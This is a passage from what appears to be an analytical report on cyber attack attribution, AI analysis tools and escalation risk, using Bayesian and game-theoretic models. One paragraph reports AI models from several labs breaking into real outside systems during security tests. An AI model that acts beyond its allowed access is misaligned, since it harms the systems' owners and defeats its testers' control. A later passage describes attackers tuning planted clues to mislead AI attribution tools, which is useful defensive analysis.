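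At a smaller heating plant, staff made the opposite mistake to the one in Illinois. When a steam turbine stopped on the same morning, the operator assumed that a contractor's engineers had made an error during maintenance, and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes the investigation, which took more than three months and confirmed that suspicion. The attackers had damaged the device they came in through, and staff had erased other logs when they reset equipment to get the plant running again, so an AI tool could not have analysed those logs either. The team tried and failed to recover data from the device's memory chip in a laboratory, and had to trace the attackers' route backwards from the plant, through a private mobile network, to a wind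 farm.

### Skill as a sign of a state

CERT Polska could not use one of the Polish wipers for attribution. A language model had probably written most of the script, which contained nonsensical comments and no distinctive features. Investigators have long used programmers' habits to link attacks, as they did with Bluenoroff's file deletion, but attackers who let a model write the code leave fewer traces of such habits.

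They have also treated skill as a sign of state backing, since a complex operation once needed a team, money and time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in September 2026 that this inference no longer works. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) summarises the cases behind its argument. Two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to search for software flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Criminals connected to a group called ShinyHunters obtained more than 2,100 cloud-service access tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A lone activist attacked European political parties.

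Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such operations are. Even a few would matter, though, because the value of a clue depends on how often it appears when the suspected explanation is false:

odds of a state afterwards = odds beforehand × (share of state operations with the clue ÷ share of other operations with the clue)

Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that a state is responsible. If 60 percent of state operations and 3 percent of others show a high level of skill, such skill is 20 times as common in state operations, and seeing it raises the probability that a state is responsible to about 95 percent. If AI tools raise the share of other operations that show this skill to 30 percent, it is only twice as common in state operations, and the probability falls to about 67 percent. An investigator who hadn't noticed the change would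 still report 95 percent. An AI analysis tool might make the same mistake, because it would have learned from years of reports in which skill really did suggest a state.

Inferring a state's involvement from an attacker's skill was never safe. In SOLAR SUNRISE, three teenagers carried out an operation that the Pentagon found organised and systematic. Investigators can still examine an attacker's targets and behaviour, which are better evidence of motive than skill is, although a clever imitator could choose them to mislead. Anthropic linked the most extensive operation in its report, against more than 20 government and defence organisations, to Russian interests because its behaviour matched that of a known group and its targets included Ukrainian military intelligence.

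In 2026 some intrusions had no human attacker. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had broken into outside systems in four incidents during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. A victim of such an accident would see a capable intruder and no ransom demand, and might reasonably suspect a foreign intelligence service. If the victim were a Chinese power company and the traffic came from an American laboratory, the evidence would correctly point to the United States but wrongly suggest a deliberate state operation.

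### Which checks worked

In the five cases where investigators established that the first suspicion was wrong, someone eventually obtained evidence directly from a person, a machine or an original file. The times in the table run from the first public or official suspicion to when investigators ruled it out or stopped treating it as the main explanation.

| Case | Time | What exposed the error | Could an AI tool have helped? |
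|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAR SUNRISE, 1998 | About 3½ weeks | Court-ordered interception, house searches, confessions | A little, by reading logs faster |
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | Under 3 weeks | A fresh federal analysis | Yes, by suggesting a call to the account's owner |
| Burlington Electric, 2016 | 3 days | Finding out what the flagged address was | Yes, almost at once |
| TV5Monde, 2015 | About 2 months | Comparing a website's servers with those of known groups | Yes, if it had the server data |
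| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | About a month | Comparing a build record with the program's contents | Yes, once an analyst had doubts |

The last column is a judgement, since nobody has run AI tools on these cases as they stood at the time. It suggests that the tools could help most with technical comparisons and least with steps that depend on people, courts or physical access. For example, a tool could tell an analyst within seconds that an address belongs to a mail provider, but it could not speed up a warrant or obtain confessions from two teenagers.

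AI tools could speed up such errors more reliably than they prevent them. In Illinois, it took two days and several people to get from a failed pump to an official report of a Russian attack. With an AI tool, the fusion centre could have produced a polished report within an hour of receiving the log. Nobody involved thought to phone Mimlitz, and faster drafting would have left them less time to think of it. A careful analyst could ask the same tool for innocent explanations of a Russian login, and it would surely suggest that an employee or contractor was travelling. But whether anyone asks depends on the analyst and the agency, whereas the tool would speed up the report either way.

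AI would therefore probably speed up both the error and the correction, but not equally. A mistake like Burlington's might be corrected before the governor issued his statement. In a case like SOLAR SUNRISE, the false suspicion would arise sooner but the confession would come at about the same time as before, so leaders would suspect the wrong party for longer, during the first days of a crisis, when they have the most reason to act.

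Outsiders also made many of the corrections. The Vermont utility contradicted the story about its own laptop, FireEye and Trend Micro helped undermine the Cyber Caliphate's claim, and Kaspersky, a Russian company, cleared North Korea of an attack that the United States later blamed on Russian officers. They could do this because they had the evidence or could obtain it, which would not be possible if an agency kept the attack secret.

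### Errors that nobody has found

No government responded with force to any of these mistakes. This is only modestly reassuring, because governments have rarely used force over a cyber attack even when they were confident who was responsible, and severe diplomatic steps, such as Albania cutting ties with Iran in 2022, are unusual. If most attributions lead to a statement, charges or sanctions, most wrong ones will too. Governments may have avoided a wrongful strike in these cases more because they are reluctant to use force than because they are good at catching errors.

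The known cases are the ones in which the truth was easiest to establish. Teenagers confessed, a contractor explained that he had been on holiday, and attackers left an unaltered copy of their program where researchers could find it. If an attack were wrongly attributed to a hostile intelligence service, the mistake might never be discovered, because the accused state would deny involvement whether or not it was guilty and the real attacker would have good reason to keep quiet. After France's cyber agency described its TV5Monde investigation at a conference in 2017, *Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack* (Suiche, 2017) noted how few companies share such information. Secret responses are even harder to assess. If an agency had quietly disabled the wrong group's servers, the victims might have blamed a technical fault and the agency might have considered the operation a success.

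The false Illinois report kept circulating among people with security clearances, and the public learned of this only because a Senate subcommittee investigated. Because other errors may have stayed secret, the published record doesn't show whether the five well-known errors are most of the serious ones or a small fraction of them. The record is better evidence of what happened after somebody had doubts. In 1998, officials thought after about a week that hackers were probably responsible, but they took more than two weeks longer to rule out Iraq.

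## Mathematical models of blame and retaliation

If the talks with Iraq had failed in 1998, American officials would have had to decide how much doubt about the source of the intrusions to accept. Mathematical models quantify that kind of decision, showing how far one false report should move a government's judgement and how other states might exploit its mistakes.

### One report counted three times

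Suppose again that a wiper has stopped the cranes in country A's port. Before any report arrives, A's analysts estimate a 0.30 probability that country B is responsible. The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real agency.

A report then links the wiper to B. Such a report would appear with probability 0.8 if B did it and 0.2 if somebody else did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the new probability that B is responsible:

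(0.30 × 0.8) ÷ (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2) = 0.63

Now suppose that an AI tool wrote the report, and that in 20 percent of cases the tool invents a link to B, whether or not B is responsible. In the other 80 percent it works as before. The report now appears with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84 if B is responsible, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 if B is not. The formula then gives a probability of only 0.50 that B is responsible.

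A's cyber agency sends the report to the military and to an ally. Both rewrite it, and the minister receives three documents that name B. Together they contain no more information than the original, so the probability that B is responsible is still 0.50. But if the minister's staff treat the documents as independent, they count the same evidence three times. The odds that B is responsible start at 3 to 7, and each document multiplies them by 0.84 ÷ 0.36, or 7/3. Three multiplications give odds of 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84.

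Whether that is enough to act on depends on what the government could gain and lose. Let the gain be the benefit of punishing a guilty state and the loss be the harm from hitting an innocent one, both compared with doing nothing. Retaliation has a positive expected value when

probability of guilt > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

If the loss is three times the gain, the threshold is 0.75.

| What the minister's staff assume | Probability that B did it | Above 0.75? |
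|---|---|---|
| One report, from a tool that never invents links | 0.63 | No |
| One report, from a tool that invents links to B in 20% of cases | 0.50 | No |
| Two copies of that report, counted as independent | 0.70 | No |
| Three copies, counted as independent | 0.84 | Yes |
| Three copies, and the tool never invents links | 0.96 | Yes |

Circular reporting alone raises A's confidence above the threshold for retaliation. A would retaliate believing it had an 84 percent chance of hitting the right state, when the actual chance was 50 percent.

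The threshold depends on the response. If wrongly imposed sanctions did only as much harm as justified ones did good, the threshold would be 0.50. For a military strike that might start a war, the harm from a mistaken strike could be 99 times the good from a justified one, which would put the threshold at 0.99. The higher threshold is a much better safeguard, but seven copies of the same report would still be enough to reach it if they were counted as independent.

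### The value of waiting

A government can also wait for more evidence. Suppose a specialist could redo the comparison between the wiper and B's known tools from the original files, and would confirm the link 90 percent of the time if B was guilty and 10 percent of the time if it was not. Starting from the correct figure of 0.50, a confirmation would raise the probability that B was guilty to 0.90 and A would retaliate, while a negative result would lower it to 0.10 and A would hold back.

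If A waits, it has a 45 percent chance of punishing a guilty state, which is worth 1, and a 5 percent chance of hitting an innocent one, which is worth −3. The expected value of waiting is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30. Retaliating at once is worth 0.50 − 1.50 = −1, and never retaliating is worth zero. A should therefore wait unless the delay would reduce the value of waiting by more than 0.30.

A minister who counted three copies and arrived at 0.84 should still want the check, because it would improve the expected result by about 0.33. But a minister who also believed that the tool never invents links would start from 0.96. A negative result would lower that figure only to 0.753, just above the threshold, so the check could not change the decision and would seem pointless.

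### Sources that share their mistakes

Reports in a real crisis are rarely exact copies or fully independent. A formula from survey statistics covers the cases in between:

effective number of sources = number of sources ÷ (1 + (number of sources − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

Three exact copies have a correlation of 1, so they count as one source. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to at most 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best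 single model and about 94 percent for nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns.

If country A asked three such models about the wiper, it would have the equivalent of about 1.7 independent sources. As a rough approximation, three answers naming B would then justify a probability of 0.64, instead of the 0.84 that three independent answers would justify. Attribution is a different task from comparing sentences, so the true correlation could be higher or lower. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they tended to make more similar mistakes.

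People often fail to allow for shared sources, even when they have money at stake. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) ran experiments in which participants formed estimates from reports that partly repeated each other. The median score was 0.68 on a scale from 0 (allowing fully for the repetition) to 1 (complete double counting), and it was still 0.65 with payments roughly doubled. In a simpler version of the task the median fell to zero, which suggests that people can handle repetition when they can easily see it. A minister's staff might therefore allow for the repetition when three reports all cite one AI summary, but miss it when the reports have been through several agencies and no longer mention the summary.

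Shared errors would also weaken the protection an alliance gets from deciding together. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models a coalition that votes on whether to retaliate. In simulations with four members, equal votes and a majority threshold usually gave the best balance between responding to real attacks and avoiding mistaken retaliation, while letting one country decide gave the worst.

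In the port example, suppose each of four allies votes to retaliate with probability 0.8 if B is guilty and 0.2 if it is not, and retaliation needs three votes. The alliance then retaliates against a guilty B 82 percent of the time and an innocent B less than 3 percent of the time. A single country would retaliate against an innocent B 20 percent of the time. But if all four allies use the same AI tool, and in 20 percent of cases the tool gives them all the same false link to B, the alliance retaliates against an innocent B 22 percent of the time. Aambø's model assumes that the members' information is independent, which he calls highly unlikely in practice.

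### How attackers adapt to mistakes

The threshold rule treats other states' behaviour as given, but a potential attacker may know how a government assigns blame and plan accordingly. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this as a game between one defender and several potential attackers.

At most one attacker gets a chance to strike, and it decides whether to take it. The defender sees a signal, not the attacker's identity. The signal stands for everything the defender knows about the incident, such as the target, the servers and the style of the code. Each attacker's operations produce each possible signal with a known probability. The defender then chooses whom to punish, if anyone.

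An attacker gains something from attacking and loses 1 if the defender punishes it. The defender gains y if it punishes the guilty party and loses 1 − y if it punishes an innocent one. It therefore retaliates when it believes an attacker is guilty with probability greater than 1 − y. This is the same rule as in the port example, and if y is 0.25 the threshold is again 0.75. Analysts in the port example assumed the starting probability, but in the game it depends on how often each attacker would choose to strike.

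Baliga and colleagues prove that the game has exactly one equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. In this equilibrium, the attackers' choices reinforce each other. If one state becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often too.

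The model separates three kinds of error. In a false alarm, the defender sees an attack that did not happen, as in 2018, when Democratic Party officials reported a test of their voter database as a suspected Russian hacking attempt. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack, as Iran did for more than a year while the Stuxnet worm damaged its centrifuges. In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker.

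Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in this model. An attacker compares its chance of being punished if it attacks with its chance if it does not, so a state that expects to be blamed for every accident has less reason not to attack. Turning misidentifications into missed attacks can't weaken deterrence. The same theorem applies to an AI tool that answers "unknown" where it would otherwise have named the wrong state, as long as the defender punishes nobody after an "unknown". This gives a strategic reason to adopt the scoring rules that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which stop rewarding models for guessing.

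Other improvements can backfire. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates against a country only if the probability that it was the attacker is at least 0.75. Iran fails to detect a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. Saudi attacks are equally likely to go undetected, to look Israeli or to look Saudi. In equilibrium, Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent. An attack that looks Israeli is then Israeli with probability 0.76, just enough for Iran to retaliate.

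Iran then improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. It can no longer be sure who launched the attacks that look Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them, and Saudi Arabia attacks more. Saudi Arabia is then behind more of the attacks that look Israeli, and the probability that such an attack came from Israel falls to 0.67. Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack at every opportunity. An AI tool that found intrusions analysts had missed, but confused the groups behind them, could have the same effect.

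Looking for certainty can also weaken deterrence. In another example, the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only a quarter of North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, American officials become more doubtful that North Korea was responsible, and the chance of retaliation falls from two-thirds to one-third. North Korea's probability of attacking rises from one-quarter to one-third.

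In both examples the defender knows how unreliable its information is and becomes more cautious. Iran hits no innocent state but suffers more attacks. Based on the model, if governments knew how often their AI tools produced false links, the main harm might be weaker deterrence rather than wrongful retaliation. Wrongful retaliation is the greater danger when they do not know.

Baliga and colleagues also examine a defender that can commit to a policy in advance. Such a defender should retaliate more often after some signals, but not after all. In their example, commitment raises the chance of retaliation after a strong signal from one-half to three-quarters and lowers it after a middling signal from one-half to zero. An attribution that rests only on an AI summary looks much more like the middling signal, which is a reason to rule out retaliation on that basis before a crisis begins.

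### When a victim prefers to say nothing

Retaliation may be pointless even when the victim knows who attacked it. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) models a game in which one attacker decides whether to strike, and then one victim decides whether to blame the attacker. Blame can range from public exposure to a counterattack.

The attacker is either vulnerable, meaning that blame would hurt it, or not vulnerable. The victim is either knowledgeable, meaning that it can tell which kind of attacker it faces, or has to rely on an estimate. Blaming a vulnerable attacker brings the victim a gain. Blaming one that is not vulnerable has a cost, because the victim looks weak or invites a further attack. Doing nothing may also have a cost, such as public anger. A victim without good knowledge should blame the attacker when

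probability that the attacker is vulnerable > (cost of blaming in vain − cost of doing nothing) ÷ (gain from blaming + cost of blaming in vain)

If the loss from blaming in vain is three times the possible gain and doing nothing brings no loss, the threshold is 0.75. If doing nothing brings a loss equal to the possible gain, the threshold falls to 0.50. These thresholds apply to the probability that the attacker is vulnerable, not that it is guilty, but public pressure would lower the threshold for guilt in the same way. In the port example, a single report would then be enough to pass the threshold for a minister who trusted the AI tool and believed the figure of 0.63, so public anger can do the same damage as circular reporting.

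Edwards and colleagues find that a rational victim often tolerates an attack. When Israel destroyed a nuclear facility under construction in Syria, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. In terms of the game, Syria knew that blame would not hurt Israel and that accusing Israel without responding would make Syria look weak. The same logic offers some protection against fabrications, because a government with no good way to punish the accused state has a reason to stay silent whether the accusation is true or false.

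Peace between two states is stable in this game only if both are vulnerable to blame. A state that is bad at attribution and doubts that its rival is vulnerable is likely to become a victim, and may decide to strike first because it has little to lose. Edwards and colleagues conclude that better attribution on both sides could make conflict less likely, although a state rarely gains from improving only its own.

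In the game, an accident or a third party could also end a peace. If the victim wrongly believes its rival is responsible and is confident enough to act, it blames the rival. The game then starts again with the roles reversed, and the rival has to decide how to respond to an act it did nothing to provoke. Both states must meet the conditions for acting before the conflict can spread. A fabricated link could start the same sequence without a third party.

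### Random, biased and exploited errors

The harm from fabricated links depends on which countries the tool tends to name. Suppose the tool in the port example still invents a link in 20 percent of cases, but divides these inventions evenly among ten countries, including B. It would then falsely name B in only 2 percent of cases, and a report naming B would justify a probability of 0.61, almost as much as the 0.63 for a tool that never invents links. Independent tools with random errors would also seldom name the same wrong country, so comparing their results would expose many fabrications.

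Errors biased towards the usual suspects are worse, because analysts already suspect the states that the tool wrongly names. Suppose a tool's invented links always point to B. If analysts start with a probability of 0.30 that B is responsible, a report from the tool justifies raising it to only 0.50. If they start at 0.60 because of B's record, the same report raises it to 0.78, which crosses the threshold without any circular reporting. B's record may justify some of that suspicion, but if it includes attacks attributed to B because of earlier fabrications, analysts are counting the tool's bias twice.

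The effect on other states depends on whether the government knows about the bias. If the government knows, it discounts reports that name B, and B can attack more safely. If it does not, it punishes B too often, and other states can attack expecting B to be blamed. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by Baliga and colleagues, similarly argues that an American policy focused only on China and Russia tempts others to attack and risks retaliation against the wrong party.

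A third party that can predict the tool's errors could do the most damage. If such a party is behind half of the attacks for which B is not responsible, and arranges its operations so that the tool names B in 90 percent of them, a report naming B would raise the probability that B is responsible only from 0.30 to 0.36. A government that did not know about the deception would still estimate that probability at 0.50, or at 0.84 after three copies of the report.

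Some evidence suggests that outsiders could predict these errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers to hard science questions that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's models, with 50 attempts at each question. On 28 percent of the questions, gpt-4.1 settled firmly on a wrong answer for everyone who tested it, although on average only two or three people tested each question. These were exam questions and the model dates from 2025, but an attacker could use the same method. Before an operation, it could run its malware and planted clues through commercial AI tools and keep the version that most reliably pointed to somebody else. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that AI could also help attackers imitate another group's style.

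The model by Baliga and colleagues also predicts that, other things being equal, such an attacker would imitate a state that is more aggressive or easier to detect, identify or copy. States with distinctive and well-documented methods are attractive to frame because evidence against them is convincing. They are probably also the states that appear most in a language model's training data, so the tool would often already be biased toward blaming the state that the attacker is trying to frame.

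Some third parties might want to provoke a conflict, not just avoid blame. Baliga and Sjostrom (2012) show in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* that a hawkish outsider can make conflict more likely with a public message alone, if each side becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression from the other. If each side tends to back down instead, the outsider cannot manipulate them in this way. A false claim of responsibility that AI tools repeated as fact could serve as the outsider's public message.

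### How well the assumptions hold

All these models need error rates, which nobody has measured for invented links, and the models of deterrence assume that the players know them. However, the conclusion of the port example does not depend much on the exact rate. One report would justify a probability of 0.59 if the tool invented links to B in 5 percent of cases, and 0.42 if it did so in 40 percent, both well below the threshold of 0.75. Counting one report three times changes the probability by more than the difference between these two figures, so an agency that cannot measure its tool's error rate would still gain a lot from tracing where each report came from.

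Leaders in the models are also rational, meaning they apply Bayes' rule and weigh gains against losses. Participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiments often did not apply Bayes' rule correctly. Baliga and colleagues allow the gain from retaliation to include a taste for vengeance or a political benefit. A leader facing an election might therefore have a lower threshold for retaliation than the country's interests would justify, which would make war more likely even though the leader is rational in the model's sense.

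Most of the games also allow only one decision to retaliate, but real governments can respond in stages, warn the suspected state and wait for its answer. Communication can change the result. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) find equilibria in which a defender with imperfect attribution deters an attacker by signalling its ability to retaliate. Talking to the accused is less useful for establishing guilt because, as Baliga and colleagues note, each state would send whatever message made retaliation against it least likely.

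The model treats the harm from hitting an innocent state as a fixed number. This is the simplification that matters most for escalation, because the actual harm depends on what that state does next. Baliga and colleagues suggest that misattribution could spread a conflict if a country punished by mistake correctly identifies who hit it and strikes back. It could also contain the conflict if the country can't tell who hit it and therefore does nothing. They leave this question to later research. Misattribution could contain a conflict in this way only if the retaliation is covert, because a government that announces its response tells the innocent state whom to blame.

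## War games, surveys and dispute records on escalation

Formal models cannot show how an innocent state would react if another government punished it for a cyber attack, and no documented case appears to exist. Researchers have instead studied how states and people respond to cyber attacks in general, by counting past disputes, surveying citizens and military cadets, and running war games. Most results point to restraint, but few come from a war or a nuclear alert, when a false attribution would be most dangerous.

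### Restraint or inadvertent escalation

Many scholars hold that cyber operations rarely make conflicts worse. Valeriano and Maness (2018) complain in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* that exaggerated claims, based on limited observations, have crowded out more measured assessments. Lonergan argues in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy* that cyber operations can limit the risk of conflict as much as increase it.

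Cyber operations could limit escalation by replacing military force. After a Turkish fighter shot down a Russian warplane, a flood of junk traffic hit the websites of Turkish state-owned banks and government offices. In a 2019 paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen treat this as a Russian response that let Moscow avoid firing missiles at Turkish bases. If states usually behave like this, a government that blamed the wrong country would probably retaliate mildly, and the innocent country would probably respond mildly too.

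Ben Buchanan, who wrote *Attributing Cyber Attacks* with Thomas Rid, warns in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* that a state can break into a rival's military networks to prepare for contingencies and regard this as defence. The rival that finds the intruder cannot tell whether it is spying or preparing an attack, so it may assume the worst. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, looks for this danger in a crisis between the United States and China, for example over Taiwan or North Korea. They chose a crisis because both governments should then react most strongly to an intrusion, whereas political and strategic considerations could suppress the reaction in calmer times.

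Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) extends the argument to nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. A nuclear-armed state might wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack because it mistook spying for sabotage, because malware had spread by accident from an ordinary military network, or because it blamed its opponent for a third party's actions.

Suppose the United States and Russia are fighting a conventional war, and American technicians find malware in the network that warns of missile launches. China or North Korea could have put it there months earlier, since Acton notes that both have reasons to get into such networks. With no time to investigate, American officials might assume that Russia planted it to blind their missile defences before a nuclear strike. When Acton wrote, American policy expressly allowed a nuclear response to a non-nuclear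 attack on such systems. Even a lesser step, such as a nuclear threat, could frighten Russia, which already worries about losing its weapons to an American first strike.

Acton leaves open how strong this pressure would be. Officials who know an attribution is uncertain might moderate their response, but they might also see the malware as the start of an attempt to disarm them. A fabricated link would weaken the reason for moderation by making officials more confident that they know the culprit.

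In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis offer a way to reconcile the two views. They argue that cyber operations relieve pressure between rivals in calm times but can push them towards war in an acute crisis. In a discussion published by the Atlantic Council, Katherine Hasty similarly says that cyber operations, like any others, are not inherently escalatory or de-escalatory. If they are right, a reassuring average over many incidents could give little warning of the most dangerous ones.

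### What the dispute records count

Valeriano, Maness and several colleagues maintain the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset, a list of publicly known cyber operations between rival states. One entry may cover thousands of intrusions if they belong to the same operation. According to the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, several people collect each entry from a news article and, in the newest version, a technical report, and the team's leaders then check it. The team records the attacker, target, method and aim, and rates severity from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for an attack that directly kills large numbers of people.

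For the Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen used an earlier version with 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. They looked for any cyber operation that the victim launched against the attacker within a year.

| Victim's cyber response within a year | Operations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 183 | 67% |
| Low-level, such as defacing a website | 54 | 20% |
| Above low level, tied to American "active defence" | 25 | 9% |
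| Above low level, all others | 10 | 4% |

Valeriano and Jensen describe an active defence in which the United States waited inside Russian and Chinese hackers' networks, gathered intelligence and then struck at specific threats. They report that responses tended to match the original attack in severity and rarely exceeded it.

The table covers only responses in cyberspace, so a victim that did nothing online may still have responded substantially in other ways. The table leaves out sanctions, criminal charges, expulsions of diplomats and air strikes, which are the steps most likely to turn a cyber incident into a wider dispute.

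The dataset also relies on public attributions. If a government blamed the wrong state and nobody found out, the dataset would list that state as the attacker, and any operation against it would look like an ordinary response. Researchers therefore can't use the dataset to determine how often governments punish innocent states or what those states do next.

Most of the entries are mild, too. The newest version has 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, of which 61 percent were espionage and 28 percent were simple disruptions. Only 10.7 percent, or about 46 incidents in 21 years, seriously degraded a target's systems. A wiper that stopped a port's cranes would belong to this group. No incident scored above 6, and scores of 7 or more imply lasting national damage and deaths. The record therefore contains no attack of the kind that would put the most pressure on a leader to use force.

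A short record can also hide a substantial risk. Suppose that none of n incidents led to military force. The highest underlying rate that would still produce such a clean record 5 percent of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The rate could be as high as 1.1 percent for 272 incidents and 6.3 percent for 46. If only ten incidents had happened during an acute military crisis, it could be as high as 26 percent. Ten is an illustrative number, and the formula treats incidents as independent, but adding hundreds of cases of peacetime spying would not lower the estimate for a crisis.

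### Israel and Albania

In the best-known military response to a cyber attack, Israel's armed forces announced on May 5, 2019, that they had stopped a cyber attack by Hamas, the Palestinian group that then governed Gaza, and had bombed the building where they said its hackers worked. Militants in Gaza had fired hundreds of rockets at Israel that weekend, and Israeli aircraft were already striking targets there. The dataset would not include this case because it excludes non-state attackers.

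Israel said the cyber attack had failed, so damage from it cannot explain the bombing. Israel probably bombed the building because it was already fighting Hamas. A government at peace has to weigh whether a cyber attack justifies starting a war, but Israel could add the building to an existing list of targets. If Israel had been wrong about the building, the mistake could have killed innocent people but would hardly have widened the conflict. The same readiness to strike would have been much more dangerous if an analyst had wrongly linked the attack to Iran, which supports Hamas.

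Albania's dispute with Iran in 2022 began in peacetime and stayed below the level of force. In July, a destructive cyberattack took down government websites and online services. According to the Modern War Institute, the attack came because Albania was hosting a conference of the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. On September 7, Prime Minister Edi Rama cut diplomatic relations with Iran and gave its embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Albania also considered invoking Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

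Albania took almost eight weeks to publicly accuse Iran and cut diplomatic ties, and it had help from Microsoft and the FBI, so the accusation was carefully considered. Iran denied responsibility. Within days of the break, hackers attacked the computer systems that Albania's police used at its borders. American agencies later judged that Iran had probably done this in retaliation for the accusation and the loss of its embassy.

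The second attack is some of the best available evidence of how an accused state behaves, because it followed the accusation and not only the original dispute. An innocent state would have at least as much reason to resent an accusation, though it might protest through courts or diplomats instead. A mistake could also spread through Article 5, because an alliance that accepted a false attribution could bring about thirty countries into a dispute with an innocent state.

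### What the public would support

Leaders also have to consider what voters would accept or demand. Kreps and Schneider found in 2019 that people were less willing to retaliate for a cyber attack than for a physical attack with the same effects (cited in Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023, *Responding to Uncertainty*). Scholars call this a firebreak, after the cleared strip that stops a forest fire from spreading. People seem to see a line between cyber operations and armed force, and they hesitate to cross it.

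Hedgecock and Sukin ran their own experiment to find out why. They described attacks to members of the public and varied the means, the damage, how long the attack went unnoticed and how certain the government was about who did it. Support for retaliation was high however much damage the attack did. It depended most on how covert the attack was, and it fell when the attribution was uncertain or the attack was discovered late. This was true of physical attacks as well as cyber ones.

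Some of the apparent firebreak against escalation may therefore be doubt about who was responsible. An AI analysis tool that invents a link between an attack and a state can remove that doubt without adding any evidence. If country A then announced that it had struck back at country B, B's voters would know who was responsible, so doubt would not restrain them.

Another experiment estimated how certain attribution must be before the public supports a response. For *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler showed 2,025 Americans pairs of scenarios and asked which response they preferred. In one scenario, intelligence sources might be 70 percent certain that China had attacked the United States, and in the other, 40 percent certain that Britain had. The proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation also varied. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With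 Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) reports that the public was ready to back a response at about 60 percent certainty.

In the port example, a fabrication could push the announced probability above that threshold. A correct reading of the AI-written report gives a 50 percent probability that country B was responsible, which is below the threshold. A minister who believed that the tool never invents links would announce 63 percent, and one whose staff had counted three copies of the report as separate evidence would announce 84 percent. Voters could not tell that either figure was too high.

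The 60 percent threshold also varies with the suspect, and is often lower for rivals than for allies. At 50 percent certainty, respondents leaned more towards retaliation against China than against Britain, and whether the suspect was a friend or rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats. A tool that tends to blame commonly suspected rivals would therefore make its mistakes about the states against which the public requires the least proof.

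Other polls find limited support for retaliation. Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 2,500 Americans about SolarWinds, a spying campaign discovered in 2020 that reached its victims through software updates. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that more than 57 percent preferred a response that was not offensive. In a study described by The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), 52 percent of 800 online respondents chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a small diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent preferred offensive escalation.

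The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes research by Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave, who found that support for harsher responses rises along a curve as people judge an attack to be more severe, with no clear line between severe and minor attacks. This seems to conflict with Hedgecock and Sukin's finding that scale made little difference. However, Leal and Musgrave measured how severe people thought an attack was, while Hedgecock and Sukin varied the damage described, so respondents may have judged severity by something other than the damage.

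### What future officers would do

A survey of West Point cadets gave more worrying results. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets how the United States should respond to an attack on its forces in Somalia that killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians. Some cadets read that it was a cyber attack and others that it was an armed one. The attacker was the Iranian army, an Iranian-sponsored insurgent group, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. Cadets could choose an armed attack, a cyber attack or sanctions, against either a state or the insurgents. They could also denounce the attack or do nothing.

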